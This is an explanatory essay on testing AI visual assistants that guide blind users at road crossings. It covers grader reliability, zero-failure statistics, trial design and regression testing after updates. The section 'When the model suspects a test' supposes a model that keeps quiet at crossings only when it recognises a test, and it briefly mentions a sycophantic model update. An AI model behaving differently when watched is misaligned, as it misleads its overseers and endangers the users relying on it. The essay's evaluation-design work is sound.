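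Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, show that a fixed list of principles still leaves much undecided. When picking the better of two answers, an AI model that weighed all the principles together agreed with a simple majority vote among them only 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Changing the grader therefore partly changes the norm, so developers should test the two together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports a similar problem within a single grader, whose verdict can depend on whether it applies the rules all at once or one by one.

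More detailed instructions for graders help only partly, because graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that a fuller rubric cut the share of disputed verdicts on rules from the EU's AI Act by 31 percentage points, but concluded that the rubric suppressed disagreement instead of resolving it.

Graders can also apply the letter of a rule against its purpose. OpenAI's specification called for models to try to prevent imminent harm, but with disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the explanation might have saved a life. A grader applying the silence rule could similarly penalise an agent for telling a user stranded in traffic, "Kerb's on your left, four steps."

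Guo and Wolfe took a precaution that would catch many such errors. They wrote a short note for each test conversation on what counts as compliance. They then wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader's labels matched. A developer of an AI visual assistant could have guides and blind users do the labelling.

AI graders are more trustworthy for comparisons than for absolute scores. When Rhodes and Singer replaced their grader with models from two other companies, one model's score varied by as much as 0.22, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. AI grading can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an agent, but it can't establish that the better one is good enough to use on a street.

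### How many crossings are enough

The developer needs to know how often dangerous failures happen, and a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on that rate. Suppose an agent assists with 300 crossings and never speaks when it should be silent. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the test rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below that.

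A handy approximation is that after *n* trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n*.

| Crossings without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | For a user who crosses ten roads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About one failure a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every ten days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every three months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every two to three years |

A single failure in 300 crossings would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

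The calculation assumes that the crossings are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Suppose the 300 consist of ten crossings at each of 30 junctions, and whether the agent recognises a crossing depends entirely on the junction. The developer has then effectively run only 30 trials, and the rate could be nearly 10%. Adding junctions, users, phones and weather conditions would improve the test more than repeating crossings at the same junctions.

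Nobody can supervise 30,000 real crossings for every version of an agent, so most of the trials must use recordings or simulations. *Omni-Life* (2026), a benchmark for real-time assistants, includes synthetic hazards that would be too dangerous to stage. It cautions that good results don't show that an assistant is ready to replace human oversight.

Testers also look for failures deliberately, for example by trying every junction with a confusing layout. This is the best way to find faults, but it can't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. An agent that fails at 12 of 40 junctions chosen for their difficulty won't necessarily fail 30% of the time on ordinary streets. Anthropic makes the same point about its own searches for bad behaviour, which it aims at interesting failures and tailors to particular models.

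### Whether the user is better off

An agent could follow a well-written norm perfectly and still not help the user. To check whether it helped, researchers have to compare what the agent said with the facts, by looking at the label themselves or walking the route. Asking users isn't enough, because they can be satisfied with answers that contain errors they can't see, as they were in the Cornell diary study.

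Tests also have to include hard cases in proportion to their importance. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* cites an older study in which the Seeing AI app and a reading device called OrCam read every word on flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. An average over everything people read at home would have hidden this difference.

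Users should help choose what to measure. Ten of the 15 people whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed stressed that delays could lead to failure or injury when surroundings change. One had asked an AI to say when it recognised the door, then pointed the phone at the door for a long time and heard nothing. A test based on that complaint would measure the time from when the door comes into view to when the agent finishes its sentence, and count silence as a failure.

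The diary study also cites an experiment by Bujacz and colleagues, in which people walked faster and made fewer errors with an in-person guide, but were better oriented and more aware of their surroundings with a remote one. Someone catching a train may care more about speed and avoiding errors, while someone learning the way to a new job may care more about orientation and awareness. Researchers can therefore ask each user beforehand what they want from the walk and judge the agent against that.

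The last stage is a supervised trial on real routes. The indoor experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which untrained guides directed a blindfolded sighted man, shows some of the choices involved. Half of the guides began with the ordinary map and half with the three-dimensional one, so that practice wouldn't favour either, and a researcher stood in the hallway to keep the man safe. The team used a sighted man because their blind adviser learned the building so quickly that after a single task she could walk back to the start without directions.

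The researchers also trained the stand-in to rely on the guides and make few decisions himself. That made it easier to compare guides, but a trial with such a user can't show whether an agent respects the user's decisions. Trials of an AI agent need blind and low-vision users, including some who are new to blindness. To deal with the learning problem, each user could walk three unfamiliar routes of similar difficulty, one with the agent, one with a visual interpreter and one with only their usual cane or dog, in random order. A mobility instructor should walk within arm's reach, because the agent can't catch a user who falls.

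Nobody has yet measured how much a guide's voice interferes with hearing traffic. Mobility instructors could test the silence rule itself more safely, without anyone having to step into the road. They could measure warning times at the kerb, as they already do with students, while the agent is silent, gives three-word messages or talks continuously. Shorter warning times when the agent talks would support the rule, while unchanged times would remove one of the main reasons for it.

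### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic cautions about its own audits. A visual assistant could recognise a test from an unusually tidy corridor, the same actor in every clip or a question that no user would ask. It might then follow the norm of keeping quiet at crossings only during tests, and chat to users when they are really crossing.

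Replayed calls help here because they come from real life. If users consent, the developer can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at similar moments in ordinary use. Suppose the agent talks out of turn at 1% of test crossings and 4% of everyday ones. The difference doesn't prove that the model detected the test, since everyday streets may be harder. Either way, the developer should use the 4% as the estimate of how often the agent talks out of turn at everyday crossings.

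Software that uses a simple detector to block speech at crossings can't recognize a test and behave differently during it. It can still fail on streets unlike those in the test, so the developer should test it separately from the model.

### After an update

Test results apply only to the version tested. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. A visual assistant's behavior can also change when the developer edits its prompt, crossing detector or the software that controls when the model can speak.

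The developer should rerun the same paired scenarios and replays after every change and compare results case by case. If the old version failed 10 of 500 cases and the new one fails 10 different ones, the failure rate is unchanged, but users face ten faults they haven't learned to work around. Some cases should stay secret and change over time, or the developer may end up training the agent to pass them.

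Small changes in an overall score mean little by themselves. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking in OpenAI's test, but the test used 596 conversations, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Users and charities also need a way to check on developers. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by Chan, proposes that developers publish test results for each behaviour in a specification, report how well models adhere to it after release, and keep a public record of serious violations. Chan also sees a risk that this pressure could lead developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the hard ones. For example, "Take care near roads" would be much easier to satisfy than the silence rule, but much less useful to someone at a kerb.

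An incident record would still miss failures that users don't notice, such as a misread dose. To find those, the developer would have to pay visual interpreters to review a random sample of calls, with the users' consent. The developer would also have to tell users about any mistake that might still matter to them.
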